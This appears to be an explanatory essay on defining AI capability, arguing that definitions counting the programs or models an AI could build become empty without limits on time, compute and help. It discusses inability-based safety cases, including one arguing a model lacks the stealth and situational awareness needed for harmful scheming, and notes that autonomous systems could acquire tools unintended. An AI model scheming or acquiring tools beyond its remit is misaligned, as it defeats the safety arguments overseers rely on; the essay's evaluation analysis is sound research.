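# Why Defining AI Capability by What a Model Could Build Fails Without Resource Limits

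## What it means to say that an AI model can do something

A capability claim states that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can or cannot do a given task, such as passing a law exam or finding a security hole in a web server. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and that learned most of its behaviour from data instead of having it written by programmers. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, take in text and produce text, including computer code. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, says that the rules and commitments made by governments and AI companies depend on precise measurement of what models can do, even though capabilities are hard to measure and to define.

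Inability claims, which say that a model cannot do a given task, matter most for safety. They usually appear in safety cases. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases were first used in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. If a model is too weak to cause the harm in question, its developer doesn't need to show that the model wouldn't try to cause it or that safeguards would prevent it, so inability claims were the natural place to start. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rest on them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were already relying mainly on such claims to argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

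Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fairly recent example. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes its reasoning. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The safety case argues that a model would need two things to do severe harm by scheming: stealth at the level of the best humans, and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot do such harm because it lacks at least one of them. The evidence for this lack comes from tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous behavior. The outside reviewers praised the case for making a clear inability claim, which avoids the harder job of proving that the model's aims are good.

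*Safety Cases* (2024) describes a standard way to make such an argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out any plan on the list. The developer fine-tunes the finished model, training it further on examples of those tasks, and shows that it still fails them. The argument has to hold with every restriction removed, as if anyone could download the model, and has to remain true as the model learns or changes in use.

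### Why "can" is harder to define than "did"

Saying that a model can do something is a claim about what it would do under conditions that perhaps nobody has tried, whereas a claim about what it did can be checked against the log of a task it was given under particular conditions. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the survey above, AI research has no widely accepted definition of "capability", partly because of this difference. Researchers can only observe how a system behaves in many contexts and form an impression of what it is capable of.

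That impression can be badly wrong. After some models were already public, users found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers. A web browser lets a model do things it otherwise could not. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of 16 ways to improve a finished model, such as better instructions, added software or a little extra training. These generally used less than 1% of the computing that went into the original training, and raised capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in that computing would have.

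So the truth of a capability claim depends on what the testers supplied, and the official definition has begun to reflect this. The 2025 edition of the survey defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform and how competently it performs them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, argues that a capability claim omitting how the testers prompted and equipped the model is really about a test set-up. The audit cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which how testers drew out a capability mattered much more on certain tasks than which version of the model they used.

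This weakens claims that a model cannot do something more than claims that it can. One convincing success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task that time, with those instructions and tools. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, concludes that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Some developers have reported that they could not rule out their own models' ability to contribute to biological, chemical or cyber harms.

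More testing would fix only part of the problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, mainly criticizes test-makers for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means.

### A model that plays chess badly but programs it well

Chess makes a good test case because it has exact rules and a precise scale of skill. Each player has an Elo rating, a number that reflects their past results. If two players' ratings differ by d, the Elo formula predicts that the lower-rated player will average 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. This average is 1/2 when the ratings are equal and 1/11 when they differ by 400.

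Language models have been poor chess players when they choose the moves themselves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, reached a rating of about 758, slightly above average and far below master level. Newer models may well do better, but the argument below does not depend on any particular model staying weak.

Models that write chess programs get much further. A program is a list of instructions written in an exact language, which a computer carries out step by step. A chess engine is a program that takes in a position and returns a move, typically by trying each legal move, then each reply, several moves deep, and scoring the positions it reaches. The engine's author doesn't have to play well, because the computer does the looking ahead. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), AI coding agents, which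 are language models with the tools to write, run and fix code, built engines in many programming languages. The best one, in Java, reached a rating of about 2,096 against opponents of known strength. Another reached only about 520, and those in LaTeX (a typesetting language) and CSS (a language for styling web pages) won no games.

The agents may need little instruction. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's site describes one such experiment, in which the request was to build a chess engine from scratch in a given language, with a test of its rating at the end. The agents can build stronger engines when a person is closely involved. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) reports an engine rated at about 3,200 on a list for chess programs, built in about a week. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, and Hogarth designed the approach and ran the training and testing.

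Suppose a model M plays chess at a rating of 758 and can write an engine that plays at 2,096. These figures come from different models, in studies that measured playing strength differently, though the gap is probably far too wide for the difference in measurement to explain. Let the task T be to score more than half the points in a long match against a club player rated 1,800. M would score about one point in 400 by choosing its own moves, while its engine would score about 85 in 100. Can M do T?

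The answer is no if only direct capability counts, meaning what M does through its own outputs without first building another program or model. Deciding whether only direct capability should count requires a clearer idea of what "can" means for a model.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start from an old philosophical idea that a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. Applied to machines, this means that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". Later work on testing, such as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), adopts this definition. Harding and Sharadin explain what "trying" means for a model by repairing simpler definitions one at a time.

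Before defining capability, an evaluator has to decide what counts as doing the task. This requires a set of test cases and, for each, a rule that separates success from failure. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin include only the mathematical function at its core, which takes a list of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. They class everything else as "background conditions": the wording of the prompt, the method of picking a token from the scores, and the filters and tools around the model.

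To say that M can do T should mean that M succeeds reliably over many cases under some set of background conditions, though not necessarily under all of them. A single correct answer isn't enough, because a program that picks tokens at random will occasionally produce the right answer to anything. The conditions matter because a model may fail reliably with one prompt and succeed with another, much as an expert who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in bad light. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most people who work with these models have roughly this definition in mind.

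This definition still counts coincidental successes. If a model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 + 34, it will be right every time, but it won't have added the numbers. Real tests have the same problem. BERT, an older language model, scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using three crude rules, one of which was to look for overlapping words. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped. A model can also score well because it memorised the test questions during training.

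On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, M can do T if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across the test cases: whenever the best explanation of M's output is that it was aimed at T, M succeeds at T. Trying, in this sense, requires no wish or intention, and Harding and Sharadin stay neutral on whether models have any. Their test for it uses only behaviour. Changes to the input that matter for the task should change the output, and other changes should not. If M is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model instructed to answer 57 fails this test because it answers 57 to both sums.

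The same test works for chess. M's choice should change if we move an enemy rook so that its intended move now loses the queen, but not if we only describe the same position in another notation. A model that passes both checks and still loses is trying to play chess but playing it badly, and these are the failures that count against a capability.

An evaluator runs many test cases under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs in which M was not trying to do T, and measures how often the rest succeeded. If M succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, M can do T. The result deserves little trust if very few outputs remain. Most refusals are discarded because they don't count as tries. On this analysis, training a model to decline harmful requests changes how often it tries but has little effect on how often its tries succeed. A refusal to write hate speech is therefore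 poor evidence that the model is unable to write it. Success after a small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the model already had the capability.

The analysis has several acknowledged weaknesses. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly every change to the input matters, so there are few irrelevant changes to use in the second half of the test. And if training were so thorough that a model could never try to write hate speech under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would call it unable. Claims of inability are also hard to establish. Because the analysis requires success under only "some" set of background conditions, an evaluator who wants to show that M cannot do T must show that every set fails, and nobody can test every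 set.

The same word leaves the chess question open. One of the background conditions that Harding and Sharadin mention is outside software that runs whatever code the model writes. M succeeds at T if it has such software, because it can write its engine, start it and pass on the engine's moves, but fails without it. They also mention a repair from the philosophy of action, under which someone can do one thing if trying to do some other available thing would bring it about. Writing an engine looks like a fair candidate for that other thing. The analysis gives "M can do T" a usable meaning once someone has decided what M may use and which indirect routes count, but those decisions have to come from outside the analysis.

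### Having an ability and being able to acquire one

Aristotle addresses this ambiguity in *On the Soul*, where he separates two ways of being potentially a knower. Every human being is potentially a knower because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is potentially a knower in a fuller sense, because that person can use the knowledge at will if nothing external prevents it. Commentators call the capacity to learn "first potentiality" and the skill gained through teaching and practice "second potentiality".

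David Lewis gave a modern version of this point in his 1976 paper *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*. He wrote that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he can, because his larynx and nervous system are capable of it. He then told readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because he can't speak Finnish. Lewis saw no contradiction, because he took "can" to mean "is compatible with certain facts", where the context determines which facts. He can speak Finnish if we hold fixed only his anatomy, but not if we also hold fixed that he never learned it. Two evaluators who disagree about whether M can beat the club player may likewise agree on every fact about M and differ only on which facts to hold fixed.

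Barbara Vetter names the layered case in her 2015 book *Potentiality*. A person who cannot play the violin but can learn to has what Vetter calls an iterated potentiality, a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality. The chain can have any number of links, and the later links can belong to something other than the thing at the start. It therefore fits M better than Aristotle's pupil does. When Lewis takes a language course, he ends up speaking Finnish himself, but when M writes an engine, the engine has the new ability and M plays no better than before. Vetter has good reason to allow long, indirect chains because she uses iterated potentialities to define what is possible at all, but someone who wants to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one does not have the same reason.

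When describing what a person can do, we can usually ignore abilities they could acquire, because acquiring them takes so long. No one says that a newborn can perform surgery. But a model can sometimes acquire an ability quickly. In Hogarth's case it took a week, which included a good deal of human work. An evaluator who reports only the figure 758 describes M's direct capability correctly, but gives the club player no useful information about a match in which M may write code first.

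The same problem affects claims that a model cannot do something. A developer may argue that a model cannot cause some harm because it lacks the tools. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that this argument gets harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because they could acquire the tools themselves without anyone intending it. Similarly, the lack of a chess engine is a weak reason to think a model will lose at chess if it can write one.

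For a safety case, which is about what happens, it hardly matters whether the model or a program it wrote did the damage. For other purposes, one can object that counting what a model could build as its own capability confuses the toolmaker with the tool. Someone who builds a crane still cannot lift a ton, and an evaluator who wants to know how well M reasons about chess positions should look at M's own moves.

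### Counting what a model can build

A constructive definition addresses the difficulty by also crediting a model with whatever the programs it writes or the models it trains can do. An ordinary program follows instructions its author wrote, while a trained model gets its behaviour from data. The numbers inside the model start out arbitrary, so its first outputs are random. A training program shows it an example, compares its output with the right one, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* gives the example of a model that gets the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. A language model that can write code can set up the same process for a new, smaller model by writing the training program, collecting or generating the data, and starting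 the run. Hogarth's engine combines ordinary program code with a small trained network that scores positions.

Someone or something also has to judge whether the product does the task. A checker is a program that decides whether a proposed answer to a task is right. For T, a fairly short checker is enough. It applies the rules of chess to reject illegal moves and recognise checkmate and draws, then adds up the points at the end of the match. Writing it takes no skill at playing chess. Many puzzles are also easier to check than to solve, such as a sudoku that takes an hour to complete but moments to check. Other tasks, such as Harding and Sharadin's example of writing beautiful poetry, have no agreed checker, so the claim that a model has built something that does the task is only as reliable as the human judgement behind it.

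Under the constructive definition, M can do T if M does T directly or can produce a program or trained model that does T. "Can produce" here means direct capability, as Harding and Sharadin analyze it, so M must reliably produce a working program or model when it tries to. By this definition M can beat the club player, which seems the right answer for anyone who has to plan around M. But the definition as it stands sets no limit on time, cost, attempts or help, so any model that can write general code counts as able to do every task that a computer can solve and check.

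## How an unlimited definition makes every general-purpose coder capable of everything

Let X be any task, and let M be any general-purpose coder, meaning a person or model that can write correct programs in an ordinary programming language.

1. M can do X if M can reliably produce a program that does X.
2. No limit applies to the time, cost, attempts or help that go into producing the program or running it.
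3. X has a checker, which always stops and always gives the right verdict on a proposed answer.
4. Some program would give a right answer to every case of X.
5. One short program, given the checker, finds an accepted answer to any case that has one.
6. M can reliably write that short program, with the checker inside it.

Therefore M can do X. Premises 1 and 2 are the unlimited definition. Only premise 6 concerns M's skill, so under this definition any two coders that can write the short program are equally capable of X, however much they differ otherwise.

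### A program that tries every program

The short program exists because programs are texts, and a computer can list all texts, starting with those of one character, then those of two, and so on. Nearly all are gibberish that the computer rejects, but the list includes every program anyone will ever write. A search program goes down the list, runs each entry, and stops when the checker accepts an output.

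There is one complication. Some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can identify all of them in advance. A search that finished each program before starting the next would sooner or later get stuck. So it has to run them in turns:

```
function SEARCH(case):
    for n = 1, 2, 3, ... without end:
        for i = 1 to n:
            run program number i on the case, for at most n steps
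            if it stopped and CHECKER(case, its output) accepts:
                return its output
```

Suppose program number k solves the case in t steps. The search first runs it to completion in round k or round t, whichever is later, unless another program prints an accepted answer sooner. If the search ends in round N, it has used about N³/3 steps, plus the checker's time. This total is always finite but rarely small. A program of only 100 characters has a number near 10^198, so reaching it takes about 10^593 steps.

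Other schedules work too. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes one that gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. Hutter adds that the search has to verify each result because a program's output can be anything. Levin and Hutter found much faster searches, but any search that ends is enough for the argument.

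For many tasks, the search can list answers instead of programs. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that trying candidate answers until a checker accepts one is guaranteed to work, but takes time exponential in the length of the answer. One could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs without having studied mathematics. Premise 4 therefore adds little, because if every case has a right answer and a checker can recognise it, the search program itself solves X.

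Some dangerous tasks have this form, such as finding an input that crashes a particular web server. The checker starts a fresh copy of the server, sends it the input and watches for a crash. If such an input exists, a loop over all inputs finds it. M can write that loop, and so can a student a few weeks into a first programming course, so both can find the security hole under the unlimited definition.

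The premise about the checker is the most likely to fail. A hundred test cases don't make a good checker for a program, because a program that contains only those hundred answers will pass. The search above avoids this problem by checking every answer instead of approving a program once. But it still returns the first answer the checker accepts, even if that answer is wrong. If the server's checker counts a slow reply as a crash, the search may well return an input that only slows the server down.

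Premise 6 is easy to satisfy for the loop, which takes about ten lines in most languages. The coding agents that built working chess engines have far more skill than the loop requires. Writing the checker can be harder, but if M can't write one, someone else may supply it, since the unlimited definition doesn't restrict help.

### Shannon's perfect chess player

Chess shows how little skill the argument demands. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could in principle play a perfect game. It considers every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of each possible game. Every game does end, because of the rule that declares a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The machine then works backwards from the final positions to find out which moves lead to a forced win, a draw or a loss:

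```
function VALUE(position):
    if the game is over:
        return +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss
        (from the side of the player to move)
    return the largest value of -VALUE(next),
        over all positions "next" that one legal move can reach
```

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. On its turn, the machine picks the move that leaves its opponent with the lowest value. The program's only chess knowledge is the rules. Shannon took the record of master games as evidence that the starting position is a draw. If he was right, this program never loses, and it would score more than half the points in a match if the club player rated 1,800 made a single losing mistake.

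The problem is how long the program would take to run. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That is true, but his own figures give a much larger number, about 3 × 10^106 years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware with 100,000 processor cores is about 10^8 times faster, which still leaves some 3 × 10^98 years.

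None of this counts under the unlimited definition. A model that plays at 758 when it picks its own moves is a perfect chess player, provided it can write the program above. The same is true of every other model that can write down the rules of chess, and it was true of Shannon in 1950. Shannon dismissed perfect play as impractical and merely legal play as trivial, and looked for a program that played skilfully. The unlimited definition doesn't distinguish between these levels of play, because a program that plays legally needs only a few more lines to play perfectly when resources are unlimited.

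Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* notes that someone who knows how to solve chess with unlimited computing power might still be 47 years away from a solution that runs on realistic computing power. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. The Arbital page also defends solutions that assume unlimited computing power, on the grounds that anyone who can't state a program that would work even in principle is confused about what the problem involves. That seems right, and Shannon's program did show that a machine could play chess. But this result applies equally to every coder, so it doesn't help predict which of two coders would win a match tonight.

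One objection is that real machines are finite, so no computer will ever finish Shannon's search, M can't play perfect chess, and the argument is about a fantasy. The objection is correct about computers. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, observes that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, and that the question is which of them are feasible. He takes an example from a letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. A program can look for a proof of a given length by checking every string of n bits, but for n = 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer gets through all 2^1000. *Transcomputational Problems* quotes a similar warning from Hans Bremermann in the early 1960s that more processing alone would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that people would have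 to look for tricks and refinements.

However, requiring the machine to be finite does not rule out Shannon's player. Any search that ends uses a finite amount of memory and a finite number of steps, even if that number is 10^120, so some finite machine is big enough for it. To rule out the player, the objector has to say how big the machine may be and how long it may run, for example one data centre for one month. The definition then has a resource limit, which is the argument's conclusion.

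### Printing the program by chance

The same conclusion follows without assuming that M can write the search program. A language model scores every possible next token, and the usual formula, softmax, gives a token with score s a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. Since e^(s/τ) is never zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so any finite program has some positive probability p of being printed in a single attempt. The chance that it hasn't appeared after N independent attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. With no limit on attempts, the model is certain to print the program eventually.

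Whether a model can print a given program depends on how the software picks tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens scored 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Greedy decoding always takes the first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, so with k = 2 the third token's probability is exactly zero. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and with p = 0.9 it also drops the third. If the program needs the third token at that point, the model will never print the program from that prompt under any of these three methods with these settings.

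Softmax on a real computer also makes some texts impossible to produce. Software rounds the tiniest probabilities to zero, and the "random" numbers usually come from a formula. If the formula's internal state has 128 bits, the model can produce at most 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) different texts from one prompt, far fewer than the number of possible 300-token programs.

So the second route often fails for models as people actually use them. Greedy sampling doesn't affect the first route, which only requires the model to write the search program. The definition remains vulnerable to the second route even when a model uses greedy or truncated sampling, because Harding and Sharadin let an evaluator vary background conditions, including how tokens are picked. The evaluator may therefore switch to softmax, and in theory to a true source of randomness.

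With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^300 = 10^1500 texts of 300 tokens, so a sampler that picks tokens uniformly at random needs about 10^1500 tries to print a particular one. Woodcock and Falletta made a similar calculation for monkeys at typewriters in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*. They assumed 200,000 chimpanzees, each pressing one of 30 keys every second until the heat death of the universe in 10^100 years, for a total of about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes. Any one chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its lifetime, but even all 200,000 together have essentially no chance of producing a short children's book. Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the famous result for infinite monkeys is misleading in a finite universe.

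A trained model is much better than a monkey, and the size of the improvement is revealing. Suppose the model gives the same probability to the right next token at each of the 300 steps:

| Probability of the right token at each step | Expected number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (uniform) | 10^1500 |
| 50% | 2 × 10^90 |
| 90% | 5 × 10^13 |
| 99% | 20 |

These figures are for one exact text. Many other texts would do the same job, so the real numbers are lower, but the gaps between good and bad coders remain vast. The coders differ only in how many tries they need, which the unlimited definition ignores, so it treats the model in the last row and the random sampler in the first row as equally capable.

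Printing the right program also doesn't identify it. Among 10^1500 printed texts, it looks much like the many others that differ from it by a single typing error that breaks them, so someone or something has to pick it out. A checker could do that, but a loop that samples programs, runs them and stops when a checker accepts one is the search program again, except that it tries programs in random rather than alphabetical order.

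The coder also has to alternate between programs instead of finishing each one before starting the next. Achille and Soatto show that sampling programs and running each to the end takes infinite time on average, even if an oracle removes all the programs that never stop. This is because infinitely many of the remaining programs run for 1/q steps, where q is the probability of sampling that program. Each adds q × 1/q = 1 step to the average, so the average is infinite.

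Without a checker, the second route shows only that the right program would appear somewhere in the model's output. If that counts as a capability, an untrained network has it too, because its random output would eventually include the same program.

### Training a model instead of writing a program

The argument also covers the models that M could train, because a trained model is a text too. It consists of a program and a long list of numbers, each stored with a fixed number of digits. A model with a billion 16-bit numbers is one of 2^16,000,000,000 possibilities, or about 10 to the power of 4.8 billion. The search program can go through them all. It can also go through training programs, which are much shorter, together with every possible set of training data, since any finite data set is a text. Either way, it runs the resulting model on the case and gives the output to the checker.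 A sampler that could print any 300-token program by luck could print a 300-token training script with the same luck.

With unlimited resources, a model that builds a better builder gets no further than a model that builds a solver directly. Achille and Soatto prove that a universal searcher can find and use any cleverer search method that exists, and will be slower than that method by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on the task.

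*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own solvers, their training procedures and the part that does the rewriting. Such an agent can only ever do tasks that are computable from the resources it started with. Answers from outside, such as a teacher's, count as a further resource. This class of tasks has no bound on running time or memory, and Lu says explicitly that the result does not limit practical improvement. An agent may well cut a task from a million years to a minute by training a better model, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about the task, but under the unlimited definition the agent was already capable of the task before that training.

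### The one distinction that survives

An unlimited definition distinguishes only between coders who can reliably write the search program and everyone else. The programming student and every language model that writes decent code, from the weakest to the strongest, count as capable of everything, while a pocket calculator, a chess engine and a person who has never programmed do not. Even this distinction holds only if M has to write the program reliably and by itself. If an evaluator supplies the loop, or counts printing the program by luck once in 10^1500 tries as success, anything that can run or print a program also qualifies.

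A definition that ignores time leaves out most of what training gives a model on checkable tasks. According to Achille and Soatto, training speeds up success on such tasks but isn't needed for it, because a checker and enough time already guarantee eventual success. They prove that the speed-up doubles with each bit of information that the training data share with the solution, so ten useful bits make the search about 1,000 times faster. A system with unlimited computing doesn't need to learn anything, and they call one that solves everything by brute force a "savant". They would measure intelligent behaviour by the success rate per unit of time or computing.

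*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the idea of a machine that can solve any problem is empty in the same way. No machine qualifies if the problems include uncomputable ones, and if they include only problems that a machine can solve, the restriction itself makes the claim true, so the claim describes the problems more than the machine. "M can do every checkable task" is a claim of this second kind. Majumdar's own definition of general intelligence includes an explicit budget for computing, memory, samples, time and tool use.

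A policy of calling every model capable and guarding against all of them would be hard to act on, though someone responsible for safety might welcome its caution. A developer with two models and one expensive set of safeguards needs to know which model to put behind them, and a label that both models carry doesn't help it choose. Read strictly, the policy would also block the release of any model that can write a loop, and it would invalidate every safety case that relies on a model being unable to do a checkable task. I expect people would respond by ignoring the label.

 

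The objection is right that evaluators should err on the side of counting too much. They can do so by setting a generous limit, such as a thousand times the computing that any plausible attacker could obtain. That limit would still count a model that needs an afternoon to find the hole in the web server, but would exclude a student whose ten-line loop would take 10^500 years to find it.

### Tasks the argument does not reach

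"Everything" in this argument means every task with a computable solution and a checker, and many tasks lack one or the other. The standard example of a task with no computable solution is deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Running a program will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but can't show that it will go on forever. Turing's proof that no program can decide this for every case already allows unlimited time.

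Other tasks are too vague for a checker to test. Hutter concedes that his fast method doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and neither does the plain search. A loop over all texts would generate every beautiful poem anyone could write, but it would have no test for recognizing one and stopping there.

An unlimited search can identify a secret only if it can test its guesses. If the right password opens a file, the search can try passwords until the file opens, so the argument applies. The argument fails for a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same encrypted text. The search lists the true message among all the false ones but can't use the encrypted text to pick it out.

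The search also assumes that M can make any number of wrong guesses. A login page that locks after three wrong passwords allows only three. The chess match has the same problem if M tests candidate engines against the club player, because the player has agreed to one match and most candidates can't make a legal move. Shannon's player avoids this problem because it can work out the consequences of each move from the rules, without an opponent.

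Shannon's player would still lose a real match played with a clock, because its search would take too long. A deadline that is part of the task rules out any search that misses it. But Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the correct move for each of the roughly 10^43 possible positions. Although he rejected it as unfeasible, under an unlimited definition M could spend as long as it likes filling in the dictionary before the match, and then look up each move in time. Only a deadline that covers building the player as well as playing the match would rule this out.

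Finally, a program outputs only information, and some tasks require moving matter. A program can print instructions for making a chemical, but making it takes ingredients, equipment and a person or robot to do the work. Checking the instructions also takes a laboratory, and each failed experiment uses up time and materials. An accurate enough simulation of the chemistry could check the instructions instead. The argument would then cover writing the instructions, but not making the chemical.

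## Turing completeness and the need to limit outside help

With unlimited time, every general-purpose coder is capable of everything, because it can write a program that tries every answer. Unlimited help has the same effect more directly, because someone can give the model a finished program to follow. Following a program takes very little skill. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that a simple machine can carry out any computation if it gets the right instructions.

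### One machine that can imitate all the others

Turing's 1936 paper described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Different lists of rules do different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing also wrote the rules for a universal machine, which reads a description of another machine and that machine's input from its tape, then carries out the described rules.

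Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* traces the flexibility of ordinary computers to two properties. They are programmable, meaning that new instructions change their behaviour, and universal, meaning that they can carry out any algorithm given the right program and enough memory and time. A universal system is called Turing complete.

A Turing machine needs very few rules to be universal. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, which has at most 15 × 2 = 30 rules. It can play chess or forecast the weather if someone writes the right program on its tape. The rules are the same in both cases, so the machine's ability to play chess comes from the program on the tape.

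Nearly all programming languages are Turing complete, so they can compute the same functions. A programmer who has only language A can use it to write an interpreter for language B, a program that reads and carries out instructions written in B. Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, therefore called it useless to compare languages by the functions they can compute. Perlis (1982), in *Epigrams on Programming*, warned of the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". He also likened the difference between a Turing machine and a modern computer to the difference between Hillary's climb of Everest and the opening of a Hilton hotel on the summit.

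The coding agents that built a good chess engine in Java struggled to do the same in LaTeX, even though both languages are Turing complete and so a perfect chess program exists in each.

Nearly every programming language can express a program that plays perfect chess, and for the same reason nearly every model may be able to play perfect chess if given the right instructions.

### Making a language model run any program

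Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that some language models, including untrained ones, are Turing complete.

A language model can only read as much text as fits in its context window, which has a fixed length. Universal computation needs memory that can grow, so Lewandowski and colleagues let the text get as long as necessary and slide the window along it from the beginning. At each step, the model reads the text in the window, and the surrounding software adds the model's output to the end of the full text and moves the window forward. The model may output more than one token per step, so the text can grow faster than the window moves.

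This procedure closely resembles a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. The Lag system in the proof keeps a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, the rule AB → D turns ABCA into BCAD, while the rule AB → DE turns it into BCADE, which is one symbol longer than the original string.

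Lewandowski and colleagues translated the universal machine with 15 states into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Of these rules, 1,843 output a single symbol and the other 14 output two. Together, the rules will run any program encoded in the starting string.

Proving that a language model is universal then only requires checking that it follows all 1,857 rules. At every step, the model receives a fixed prompt and two symbols, and the software picks the highest-scoring token. The model therefore always responds to a given pair as it did in the test, so 1,857 checks cover infinitely many possible computations.

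The study used a trained model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download. An automated search looked for a system prompt, an instruction that the software puts before every input, taking into account the rules the model had got wrong after each attempt. The final prompt contains the entire list of rules, and with it the model followed all 1,857. The researchers had earlier got the same result with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders could no longer check it after Google retired that model.

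Llama 4 only finds a pair of symbols in a list and copies what is next to it, roughly what the "find" command in a word processor does. The prompt supplies the rules, the starting string supplies the program, and the surrounding software supplies the memory.

The untrained models were networks with random internal numbers. Lewandowski and colleagues froze these numbers and trained two other networks around them, without using a prompt. An encoder turned each symbol into a list of numbers for the random network to process, and a decoder turned the random network's output back into a symbol. They tried three designs of random network, with 30 random starting points for each. Every run ended with all 1,857 rules correct once the lists were 64 numbers long, sometimes after only about 1,000 rounds of training.

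Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's programmability but isn't the source of its computing power. Programmability means how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. Training lets a model take instructions in English instead of needing a specially constructed code.

Lewandowski and colleagues also conclude that, since a suitable prompt exists for every computable behaviour, anyone testing a model can in principle blame any failure on the prompt. Several well-known papers report that language models cannot plan or reason logically, and Lewandowski and colleagues regard these results as failures to find the right prompt. However, they accept that some computations are too demanding for anyone to get out of a model in practice.

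If evaluators adopted this view, they could never correctly claim that a model is unable to do a computable task. Harding and Sharadin's analysis doesn't avoid this problem, because it lets the evaluator choose the prompt. If the prompt and the text after it can contain anything, they can contain a complete chess engine, and Llama 4 then plays as well as that engine. It does so through its own outputs, without building anything, so even a definition that counts only direct capability fails. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying doesn't exclude this case either, because a well-written simulated engine passes it.

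### How much of the computing power belongs to the model

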